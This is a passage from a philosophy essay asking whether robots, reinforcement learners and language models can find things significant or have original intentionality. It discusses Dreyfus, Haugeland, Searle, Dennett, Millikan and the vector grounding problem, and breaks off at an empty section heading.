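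The body does very little of this in the robots Hoffmann and Patni review, which are mostly from 2022 to 2024. One widely used model, RT-X, gets camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit". It outputs seven numbers: three for the position of the gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Each number can take 256 values. Neither the input nor the output describes the robot's joints, so one model can control many different arms. The model sends new commands only three to ten times a second, too slowly for many real tasks.

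They also object to how the robots learn. In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in an arena. In each pair, one kitten walked around and its movements carried the other along on a trolley, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could place their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at approaching objects. Robots usually learn from recordings made while a person operates them by remote control, which puts them in the position of the kitten on the trolley. However, Hoffmann and Patni point out that the recordings, unlike that kitten's experience, can include the operator's commands as well as the camera images.

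They grant that the new systems improve on early AI, since the networks learn their representations from data and some cope with change by looking again and replanning. But they argue that most of the intelligence is in the large model and that the body is a peripheral device. They add that builders often treat affordances as properties of objects alone, which would mean that a chair affords sitting even to a robot arm.

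Builders have worked on several of these complaints, and some expect that enough data will "solve robotics". Hoffmann and Patni themselves report projects that add touch, sketch the path of a movement or break instructions into finer steps. The complaint about a single slow loop no longer applies to every such robot. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0, a model that outputs continuous movements at up to 50 commands a second. Helix, which the company Figure announced in 2025, has a large model that interprets the scene several times a second and a small one that updates the motor commands 200 times a second.

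None of this criticism is about significance, though. A pair of legs that walks down a slope with no controller makes excellent use of its body, but the slope means nothing to it. RT-2 uses its body poorly, yet it picked up a rock when its developers asked it for an improvised hammer. A robot could therefore be strongly embodied without taking anything as equipment, and perhaps could also take things as equipment without being strongly embodied.

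### What success or failure can prove

The table compares the four kinds of system using the reconstructed list of differences between use and bare response. It leaves out whether the system cares about anything, because the only relevant feature of these designs is a reward that a programmer chose.

| | Allen | Pengi | Freeman's model | Language and vision robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the thing is for | No. It avoids chairs and people alike. | Yes, in the game. Any well-placed cube will do. | Partly. Past rewards shape its response to a smell. | Often, as with the rock. |
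| Other things and the task | Barely. One layer can override another. | Yes, in the game. A cube is worth kicking if a bee is in line. | Partly. Each new smell shifts the response to the rest. | Often. A new instruction changes what they pick up. |
| Its own standard | No. | No. The designers decided which moves are good. | No. The programmer decides what counts as a reward. | No. The engineers and users set the task. |
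| Breakdown | No. Its lower layers just carry on. | Partly. It drops a trick that a bee has spoiled. | Partly. It can move to another attractor. | Partly. Some look again and replan. |

Wheeler thought a successful science built on Heidegger's ideas would vindicate Heidegger, but the failures of ordinary AI wouldn't. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, thinks even such a science would prove too little. He complains that Dreyfus was too receptive to neural models like Freeman's, which reduce intelligence to electrical events and leave out consciousness, intentionality and mental acts. He also says that a model of a brain is different from the brain itself.

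Sharkey is right that a working model of a rabbit's olfactory bulb wouldn't have to find carrots significant. But if success can't count in a machine's favour, failure shouldn't count against it, and Dreyfus relied on failures. A failure shows at most that a particular design couldn't do a particular job. Cog, for example, might have failed because it lacked a world or because the project was short of staff.

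A system's success is more informative than its failure, because it shows that the task doesn't require whatever the system lacks. Pengi shows that a player can coordinate several ice cubes without keeping a lasting record of each one. If Dreyfus is also right that the cubes don't solicit Pengi to do anything, then coordinating them doesn't require solicitation either. Similarly, when RT-2 picks a rock as a makeshift hammer, Dreyfus would have to say either that the rock had some significance for the robot or that a machine can find a makeshift hammer without such significance.

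## The argument that nothing is at stake for a machine

When RT-2 picked a rock as a makeshift hammer, nothing hung on the choice for the robot itself. It wouldn't have lost its job or felt foolish if it had picked a sponge. Many philosophers think that the rock therefore had no significance for it. Their argument usually has this form:

1. A thing can be significant only for a being to which something matters.
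2. Nothing matters to a machine.
3. Therefore nothing is significant for a machine.

The opening premise follows Heidegger, for whom a hammer has a purpose only because someone has a stake in how her own life goes. An engineer could instead define significance as a set of relations between tools and tasks, which a database can record, but that definition would leave out the stake that the argument is about. So the dispute is mainly about whether anything matters to a machine. Philosophers who deny that anything does have quite different reasons, and a machine could meet the conditions some of them set without meeting the rest.

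### Haugeland's pet rat

Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn comes from *Understanding natural language* (1979), an essay about what a system needs in order to read. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, retells one of his examples. A woman had a pet rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded.

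German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argues that a translator can choose the right one only by appreciating that the incident being described was embarrassing. To appreciate that, the translator needs a sense of self that matters to her and that events can compromise.

Haugeland distinguishes having something at stake from three other things a reader needs in order to understand a text. She has to interpret each part in light of the rest, as a chess move makes sense only given the earlier moves. She needs common sense, for example to see that if someone left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet", "it" means the raincoat. And she has to keep track of the situation as a story unfolds. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) grants that current language models appear to do all three. ChatGPT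 gave him the right answer about the raincoat and a sensible reason for it.

Lemelin still denies that these models understand anything. He rejects what he calls *additive* views, which treat caring as one more component added to a system that can already read. He thinks caring changes what the other abilities are, so a person and a language model that interpret the same sentence correctly are exercising different abilities. A common reply is that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lemelin answers that without care, the machine isn't doing the same thing.

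The rat example no longer works as a prediction about translation, because a language model can learn from text that people find such incidents embarrassing and choose "bashful" for that reason. Lemelin's version avoids this problem because it makes no prediction about output, but then the rat example gives us no reason to believe that caring makes the difference, and we need another one. Haugeland was also less categorical than his slogan suggests, since he wrote that machines lack personality "at present".

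### Being committed to getting an object right

Haugeland gave a more general argument in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his 1998 collection *Having Thought*. It starts from the question of how anyone can be wrong about an object. Suppose a walker takes a distant cow for a deer. We want to say she made a mistake, but if "deer" just means whatever she tends to call a deer, it means "deer or distant cow", and she was right.

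Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains Haugeland's solution, which involves two kinds of skill. *Mundane* skills are abilities to recognise and handle things, such as telling deer from cows. *Constitutive* skills are abilities to tell whether the results fit the standards for things of that kind. Suppose a walker sees what she takes to be a deer at noon, then comes closer and sees a cow at five past. The two findings conflict only because deer don't turn into cows. Since every closer look also shows a cow, she must reject the first finding.

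This works only if she is committed to the standard. If she dropped it whenever it caused trouble, nothing could ever show that she was wrong. So she has to look again, improve her way of recognising deer, or, if nothing helps, revise the standard or "give up the game". Haugeland had scientists in mind. A biologist whose whole discipline stops working may have to abandon it, along with her professional identity. According to Lemelin, Haugeland takes Heidegger's talk of death to refer to this kind of collapse in a way of making sense of things, which has little to do with biological survival.

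Software can do some of this. A program that tracks animals on video could assume that an animal's species stays the same from one frame to the next, and correct its labels accordingly. Bielecka and Bielecki argue in Philosophical Problems in Science (2025) that a robot must go further and verify its model of a scene by comparing the internal states it predicted with the ones it reached. They say current vision-language models don't do this. They propose an engineering task and don't mention stakes. Haugeland would presumably say that the tracking program isn't committed to its assumption, because it would keep running if a programmer deleted the assumption.

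In the same journal issue, Krzanowski argues that even a conscious machine might lack this kind of commitment. He imagines a person deliberately copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that she can't read. She is conscious, but the hieroglyphs mean nothing to her. He concludes that meaning also requires beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. He thinks language models don't have such beliefs, though he accepts that a sufficiently complex system could in principle develop them. The example shows that consciousness isn't enough for meaning, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because they can often answer questions about a text or continue it, and the copyist can't.

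Jackman thinks Haugeland makes the standards too rigid. Suppose everything people have ever called a cat turned out to be a robot. On Haugeland's account, there would never have been any cats, since being an animal is part of the standard. Jackman thinks we would instead say we had been wrong about cats. If so, we can revise our standards, as well as individual findings, in light of the objects without abandoning the practice. A program that tests its general assumptions against its observations would then be doing a modest version of what the biologist does. Jackman also points out that people nearly always have some inconsistent beliefs. So inconsistent answers from a language model can't show that it lacks commitment, unless we are willing to say the same about people.

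### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built on Haugeland's work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do *reckoning*, which includes arithmetic, logic, and the classification and prediction that neural networks are good at. He defines *judgment* as deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone who exercises judgment knows that her way of dividing the world into objects may distort or leave out some of what is there, and she holds herself responsible for getting it right.

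Suppose engineers train a program to read chest X-rays from several hospitals, one of which has sicker patients and a different scanner. The program may learn to recognise the scanner, which improves its score on the training images. The engineers regard this as a failure because they care about the patients' lungs. A second program could search for such shortcuts, but somebody would first have to decide that relying on the scanner counts as a failure.

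Smith thinks AI is nowhere near judgment, which is weaker than saying that no machine could have it. He worries that people will give reckoning systems tasks that need judgment. But judgment in his sense is a demanding ideal. A bored clerk may stamp forms all day without exercising it, yet the stamp, the coffee and the clock still matter to him. So a machine's lack of judgment doesn't show that nothing matters to it.

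### The argument from life

Another group of philosophers starts with metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas pointed out that a stone continues to exist without doing anything, whereas an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die. The organism therefore has needs, and Jonas thought that interest and concern begin with these needs. He contrasted organisms with self-steering weapons such as torpedoes, which serve a purpose but have none of their own.

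Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo turned this into a theory of *sense-making*, an organism's activity of dealing with its surroundings in terms of what they mean for it. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together, and these parts keep the making going. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production.
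2. The process can fail. Some conditions help it continue and others threaten it.
3. So these conditions are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.
4. If the cell can detect that it is heading for trouble and change course, it responds to conditions as good or bad.
5. It therefore has a point of view, though a very simple one.

Varela's example was a bacterium that swims towards sugar. A sugar molecule has the same structure everywhere, but it is food only for something that can live on it. Di Paolo added the fourth step in 2005, when he argued that self-production alone is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps itself going or doesn't. For things to be better or worse for the cell, it must also regulate itself before it breaks down.

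According to this argument, a computer fails the first condition for having anything at stake, because other machines make its chips and someone can switch it off for a year and then back on without harming it.

Critics can object that a system can maintain itself without anything being good or bad for it. A candle flame maintains itself, because its heat melts more wax and draws in fresh air. A draught can put it out, but hardly anyone thinks draughts are bad *for* the flame. Defenders reply that a flame has no membrane and doesn't regulate itself. But machines can regulate themselves, so defenders need to explain why regulation counts only in a system that also produces itself. Their best answer is that only such a system regulates itself for the sake of its own existence. But the definition of self-production doesn't settle whether this is true. Maturana and Varela originally described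 living things as purposeless machines, and Varela changed his mind only later.

The theory also has trouble with things that matter more to an animal than its survival. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If only staying alive is good for the bee, stinging is a mistake, yet defending the hive is one of the clearest examples of something mattering to a bee. Di Paolo and others allow for further norms, including those of habits, which sustain themselves because the animal keeps exercising them. This is sensible, but it weakens the case against machines, since a robot could have self-sustaining habits too. In 2003, Di Paolo proposed building such robots.

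The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

The argument from life and Haugeland's argument conflict. A bacterium has something at stake in Varela's sense, but it has no standards by which it could be wrong and no discipline it could give up. Avoiding death is not the kind of stake Haugeland means. Someone who rejects machine understanding on both grounds has to explain why metabolism and commitment should both be necessary.

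### Dreyfus's demand for a body like ours

In 2007 Dreyfus argued that even a correct computer version of Freeman's model would need a model of a body like ours. He said that what we notice depends on our needs, pleasures, pains, size and way of moving, as well as on our culture and how we see ourselves.

Dreyfus had already given a reason for starting with the body in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He suggested that detached reasoning may depend on and be guided by "lower" abilities that people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. This would explain why computers were good at logic and bad at recognising patterns. The philosopher Larry Hauser finds the emphasis on shared abilities ironic. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, he observes that people used to deny minds to animals because animals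 can't calculate, but now that machines can, people deny them minds because they lack the perception and emotion that animals have.

The irony doesn't refute Dreyfus, since lower abilities might be necessary for higher ones. But his requirement of a body like ours is too strong to show that nothing is significant to a machine. He was writing about the significance we share with animals, and carrots are significant to a rabbit even though it doesn't have our size, our way of moving or our culture. So a human-like body may be necessary for human significance, but not for significance in general.

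Dreyfus can reply that he was asking what a machine needs to act intelligently in *our* world. A machine that cared only about its own temperature might not understand our chairs or birthday parties. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns how much of our world a machine could share. A guide dog, for example, shares enough of it to stop at kerbs and steer its owner around obstacles, but doesn't understand mortgages.

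In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman argues that even ordinary computers have a significant subset of the features of human understanding, and that asking whether machines "really" understand is only a dispute about definitions, though an ethical question remains. His view is attractive for borderline cases, where there may be no further fact that decides whether to use the word. It is less convincing here, because whether anything is good or bad for a machine doesn't seem to depend on how we define "understand".

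### Rewards as stakes

Dreyfus himself provides material for a reply. In a note, he specifies the kind of reinforcement learning he would add to Freeman's model, which is *temporal-difference learning*. The learner estimates a *value* for each situation, which is the reward it can expect from then on. After each step it calculates an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *V* is the estimated value of a situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

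Suppose that eating a carrot brings a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. An experienced rabbit gives a value of 1 to being at the carrot, 0.9 to being one hop away and 0.81 to being two hops away. When it hops from two away to one away, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, which means things are going as expected. Now suppose it lands, sees a wire fence in front of the carrot and gives this situation a value of only 0.2. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.63, which means things are going worse than expected.

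The rabbit then lowers its estimate for the earlier situation. In the *actor-critic* version, which Dreyfus recommends, the error also makes the rabbit less likely to repeat the hop. Dreyfus adds that a sudden drop in expected reward could make the brain switch to another learned action, such as dragging the carrot.

This looks a lot like having something at stake, because the learner has a running measure of whether things are getting better or worse and changes its behaviour accordingly. Brains seem to use something similar. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this kind of error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, and their firing dipped when a signal had predicted juice and none came. If such a process is part of why juice matters to a monkey, anyone who calls it irrelevant in a program needs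 to explain the difference.

### Does a system care about its reward?

Reward changes the numbers in a network so that some behaviour becomes more likely. It doesn't follow that the network aims at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, warned against assuming from the word "reward" that it is something the system wants. Developers often train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. When someone later uses the model, usually no rating arrives and the numbers don't change. Krzanowski says this kind of training refines the output but doesn't give a model intentionality.

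A reward signal that stopped months ago isn't itself at stake now, but it might have produced a system that cares about something other than reward. Evolution shaped our taste for sugar through its effects on survival and reproduction, yet a child who wants a biscuit cares about the biscuit. We need a way to tell whether a system's behaviour depends on what an outcome is worth to it now, or only on what its past behaviour brought.

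Psychologists have developed a test of whether rats act on what they expect to get. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then fed some of the rats the pellets and gave them a drug that caused nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those that had been ill pressed less often. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, so both groups had the same history of reward for pressing. The difference must come from what the rats expected to get. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing anyway.

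The learner in Dreyfus's note would also keep pressing. It attaches values to situations and changes the lever's value only after pressing it again, and Dreyfus says it needs no expectation of a goal. It is a good model of the overtrained rats, and perhaps of the absorbed skill that interested Dreyfus. But some AI programs also store what each action leads to and recalculate the result's value. Such a program would stop pressing at once, like the other rats. So a machine can pass this test, and passing it is better evidence of caring than responding to reward during training. The evidence is still limited, because the rats felt sick, whereas the program only had a number changed.

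Reward numbers differ from pleasure and pain in another way. Suppose a program runs forever with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and its designer adds 5 to the reward at every step. Every value rises by 50, so the best course of action stays the same. The program's behavior would not reveal whether its rewards were pleasant or only less unpleasant than the alternatives.

If a run can end, the sign of the reward affects what the program does. When each step brings a reward of 1 and stopping is worth 0, the program avoids the end. When each step brings −1, it ends the run as soon as it can. This gives some support to Jonas and his successors, because the possibility of ending makes the difference between good and bad affect what a system does. But the end of a video game is enough to produce this effect, and a program doesn't die when it loses a game.

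### Machines that must keep themselves within limits

Some researchers have designed machines to regulate their own internal state. In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, which had four connected electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay within limits. When a needle moved outside its limits, its unit switched to new connections, more or less at random, until the needles settled again.

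Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined this idea with reinforcement learning in 2014. In their model, reward is the amount by which an action brings the body closer to its ideal state. We can apply a simple version to a robot whose ideal battery charge is 80%:

| Charge before | Charge after | Distance from 80% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | falls from 50 to 30 | 20 |
| 70% | 90% | 10 both times | 0 |
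| 80% | 100% | rises from 0 to 20 | −20 |

The same 20 points of charge can be good, indifferent or bad for the robot, depending on its condition. This partly answers Heidegger's complaint about values attached to neutral things, because the socket has no fixed value. The figure of 80% needn't be arbitrary, since many batteries wear out faster if they stay full. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went further, proposing robots built from soft, easily damaged materials with sensors that detect the damage. They suggested that such a machine might have something like feelings.

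A defender of the argument from life will ask whether the limits are the robot's own. An experiment Di Paolo published in 2000 shows why this matters. He simulated a robot that steered towards lights and whose artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity went out of bounds. After he swapped its left and right light sensors, the robot went the wrong way at first but eventually learned to approach lights again. This is impressive because it had never experienced the swap before. But the robot didn't need light to keep going. Di Paolo had used an artificial form of evolution to select networks that both approached lights and kept their neurons within bounds, and this selection connected the two.

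An engineer could remove that gap by running the robot on solar power, so that it stops for good if it stays in the dark. The robot still wouldn't make its own parts, but it is hard to see why that should decide whether anything matters to it. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that other people made, and her life matters to her no less. The comparison isn't exact, because most of her body does renew itself. But if things mattered to her because her body makes its own parts, we might expect them to matter a little less with each artificial part, which seems implausible.

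In *AI wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give a different argument, which doesn't depend on a machine having a battery or metabolism. They discuss *language agents*, programs that use a language model to write down observations, goals and plans and then act on them. They argue that, on several leading theories, a being has desires if its states play the right part in producing its behaviour, and that some language agents have such states. Things could then go well or badly for these agents, and they conclude that some of them may have wellbeing.

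The argument is only as strong as those theories of desire. Suppose an agent's file contains the goal of organising a party, and someone deletes that line along with the plans that depend on it. The agent stops sending invitations and takes up the next goal on its list. People also drop goals, but having to cancel her own party usually frustrates a person's other desires, such as wanting to see her friends. An agent with many connected goals might restore the deleted one because the others depended on it. Haugeland would ask whether it was prepared to give up those other goals too, and what it would lose if it did.

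## Accounts of intentionality that do not start from Heidegger

Suppose a language agent planning a party writes "buy candles" in its file. Even if the party doesn't matter to the agent, we can ask whether the state that produced the note is about candles. Many philosophers begin with questions like this, about how a single state relates to a single kind of thing, and never mention a world in Heidegger's sense. If one of their accounts is right, a machine might have original intentionality without having a world or caring about anything.

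### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers no, although the story leaves this unstated. It relies on a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story. Searle's argument against them goes as follows:

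1. Searle, who reads no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He doesn't know what any of these are.
2. A rule book in English tells him which characters to hand back in response to which others. It identifies them only by their shapes.
3. The rule book is so good that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
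4. He still doesn't understand a word of the story.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.
6. So running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

The underlying idea is that rules about shapes don't determine what the shapes mean. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, argues that this is because the same formal system allows endlessly many interpretations. A program that adds columns of figures works the same way whether the figures stand for rainfall or debts.

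Searle concludes that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. He says we speak of an automatic door "knowing" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. In later work he distinguishes the door from things with derived intentionality, such as the printed word "no", which really does mean no because English speakers use it that way. The door has no knowledge at all, and we only talk as if it did, as when we call a dry lawn thirsty.

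Some critics reply that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer is incomplete. A clerk could memorise a chess program written entirely in numbers and, by carrying it out, play excellent chess without knowing that she was playing. So what a person does by following rules in her head can have features she doesn't know about, and Searle needs a further reason why understanding couldn't be one of them. He is more convincing when he says that his critics have no evidence that the system understands apart from its good answers, since whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

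Another reply to Searle's Chinese Room argument puts the computer in a robot that can see, walk and hammer nails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to something through a causal connection with it. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from its camera, and some that he hands out move its arms, but he doesn't know this. He also points out that the reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, since it adds causal connections to the outside world. Defenders of the reply can accept this second point. Searle's ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot's states are about nails, because he is only one part of the robot, and a carpenter can know about nails even though his individual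 nerve cells don't.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He says that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would have intentionality, and that we can find out only through research whether other materials could have those powers. But he doesn't say what the powers are, so we can't check whether a robot has them. His 1980 argument doesn't make intentionality depend on care or a web of equipment.

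### The know-how behind Searle's mental states

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle comes closer to Dreyfus by arguing that beliefs and intentions have definite content only against what he calls the *Background*, a body of know-how that doesn't consist of further beliefs. People who hear "cut the grass" and "cut the cake" know to mow the grass and slice the cake, although "cut" has the same literal meaning in both. Writing down the missing know-how as rules wouldn't help, for much the same reason as in Dreyfus's regress.

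For Searle, the Background is a feature of the brain, whereas Heidegger's world is public and includes real objects such as hammers. Searle says a brain in a vat that only hallucinated would have the same Background as a person with the same thoughts. Searle and Dreyfus also disagreed about skilled action. Searle held that a tennis stroke involves an intention that specifies what would count as success, but Dreyfus thought an absorbed player could respond to the situation without representing success.

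An AI system would therefore need humanlike know-how to satisfy Searle, but it would not need to have dealt with a real hammer. A language model can explain how to cut grass and how to cut a cake. Searle would presumably call this a simulation of know-how, for the reasons he gives in his Chinese room argument.

### Whether aboutness depends on experience

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that an unconscious state has intentionality only if it could become conscious. His reason is that people think of things under particular aspects. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen may want water without wanting H₂O. She would reach for the same glass either way, so her movement doesn't show which she wants. Searle thinks facts about her nerve cells don't settle this either. In his view, it depends only on how things seem, or could seem, to her.

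Wanting something *as* water sounds a lot like Heidegger's as-structure, but Heidegger would look for the aspect in how the woman in Searle's example deals with cups, thirst and washing. The example doesn't rule this out. She might refuse a bottle labelled "H₂O", so everything she would do, rather than just one movement, may distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) gave a more direct argument that having experiences is enough for intentionality. If a brain in a vat had experiences that exactly matched a carpenter's, it might seem to see a hammer on a bench, and this experience would be accurate only if there were a hammer there. The experience would therefore be directed at something, although the brain had never had any contact with tools.

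The main difficulty for such views is that scientists explain much behaviour by states that nobody experiences. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to objects there far more accurately than chance. Something in them seems to represent where the object is. Searle can reply that this state has no intentionality of its own, but then he needs another explanation of why describing it as a representation works so well.

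If these views are right, a language model without experience has no original intentionality, however well it performs. But a conscious machine might have original intentionality without having a world, for example if it experienced a blue patch but cared about nothing. Dreyfus would consider this far too little, since he wanted the machine to experience a situation as calling for action.

### Dennett's intentional stance

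Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate what its circuits will do from the laws of physics, or work out what its program will do from its design. Or we can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what move would be sensible. He called this last method the *intentional stance*. In "True Believers" (1981) he claimed that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, and that there is nothing more to having them.

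We still can't attribute beliefs however we like, because some attributions predict well and others don't. Dennett also answered the worry that a system's states can be interpreted in endless ways. A simple thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water level in a tank, so its state is barely about temperature. As engineers give it more sensors and more ways to act, it suits fewer other jobs, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

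Daniel Dennett denies that original intentionality marks a deep divide between people and machines. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagines someone who wants to survive in a deep freeze until the 25th century and builds a robot to protect the freezer. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and form plans that its builder couldn't foresee. If the robot's intentionality is only derived, because it exists to serve someone else's purposes, then ours is derived too, since natural selection built us as devices for preserving genes. Dennett accepts that ours is derived and thinks it is none the worse for that.

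The comparison changes what "derived" means, because a road sign gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about deer, and natural selection has no thoughts. But this difference may help Dennett's argument more than it hurts it. If a process without thoughts produced creatures whose states are about things, then the fact that training is a process without thoughts is not by itself an objection to machine intentionality.

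The most common objection from philosophers concerns how the machine works inside. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up its answers. It would be as predictable as a person, but hardly anyone would say it has beliefs. Dennett dismissed such cases because the lookup table would be too large to fit in the universe. The example still suggests that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it has beliefs.

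On Dennett's account, an AI system could have beliefs without having a world in Heidegger's sense. Someone taking the intentional stance has to attribute aims to the system, but needn't suppose that its existence is an issue for it. Language models are awkward cases because the stance works better for some of their behaviour than for the rest. A user who assumes that a chatbot knows the capital of France will predict its answer correctly. But when a model fails the car-wash question under one prompt and usually passes it under another, it is hard to say whether it believed all along that the car had to be at the car wash. Dennett would accept that there is no precise answer.

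### The frog and the fly

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain what makes an inner state be about something, regardless of whether anyone is predicting the system's behavior. Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire because fire causes it. Natural signs can't be mistaken the way beliefs can, so he added functions to his account. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" misrepresents the tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is.

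Engineers gave the gauge its function, so Dretske needed to explain how functions could arise without designers. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argues that learning can produce them. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. A state of its brain indicated the orange and black pattern, and learning connects that state to avoidance because it indicated the pattern. The state now has the function of indicating the pattern, and it helps explain this particular bird's behavior. Dretske thought inherited reflexes were different, because natural selection explains why animals with the reflex exist, not why an individual animal behaves as it does.

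Millikan looked instead at the mechanisms that use a state, which she called its *consumers*. A state represents whatever has to be the case for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why evolution or learning preserved them. A frog is the standard test. Cells in its retina respond to small, dark, moving objects, and their firing makes the tongue strike. In the wild this usually catches a fly, but the frog will also strike at a pellet. At least three descriptions of the cells' signal are possible:

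| What the signal represents | A pellet goes past | A poisonous fly goes past |
|---|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| A fly | Mistaken | Correct |
| Food | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Millikan holds that the frog's visual cells represent food, because the stomach can nourish the frog only if the tongue brings back something nutritious. Karen Neander, who also based content on functions, thought they represent a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the cells respond to. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which description is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was a fly, and nearly every fly was food, so the same frogs would have survived whether their cells represented food, flies or small, dark, moving things.

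Under all three descriptions, the signal is about something even if the frog does not take the fly *as* anything. This is why function-based theories do not need a world. By Heidegger's standard the frog, like the bee, only behaves. Dretske and Millikan could agree that the frog has no idea what food is and still hold that its signal is directed at something and can be wrong.

Training a neural network resembles learning in the way that matters to Dretske, because it preserves changes that improve results. If a state helps because it carries information about something, training has arguably given it the function of carrying that information, even if no engineer knows the state exists. It is harder to say whether a language model's states have the function of tracking flies or only the word "fly".

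### From symbols to vectors

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question in 1990, which he called the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that each string of characters leads only to other strings, never to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to a system's ability to recognise things through its senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a post on his blog, includes a language model's summary of his current view that such models lack the sensory experience that would ground their symbols.

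Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate the problem for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind | What it connects a state for "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
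| Communicative | What another speaker means by the word |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect one representation to another, and we would still have to explain what the stored picture or database entry is about. This applies to Harnad's solution too. (They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how people reason with them.)

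One account, based on theories like Millikan's, sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have preserved it because it carries that information. On this account, language models can satisfy the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. The models' connection to the world is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their connection to it is also indirect.

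The requirement about selection is harder to satisfy, because the immediate task in training is only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage, in which developers adjust a model using people's judgements. Suppose judges compare two answers about the boiling point of water on a high mountain, one giving the sea-level figure and the other a lower, more accurate one. Training makes the accurate answer more likely and strengthens the network states that helped produce it. Those states succeed or fail depending on how water behaves, not just on how people write about it.

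Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model can develop an internal map of the board. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) concludes that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body, and that adding a camera or a robot arm doesn't help by itself. In a later summary, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière call recent robot models more interesting cases, since training preserves some of their states because those states help the robot act successfully.

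The frog's signal might represent food or only something that looks like food, and a similar ambiguity is a serious problem here. Judges reward answers they believe are accurate, so when they share a misconception, training reinforces it. The function of the model's states might therefore be to track what is true, or only what judges will accept. The case for truth is stronger when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing code that runs correctly.

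### Objections to the claim that language models are grounded

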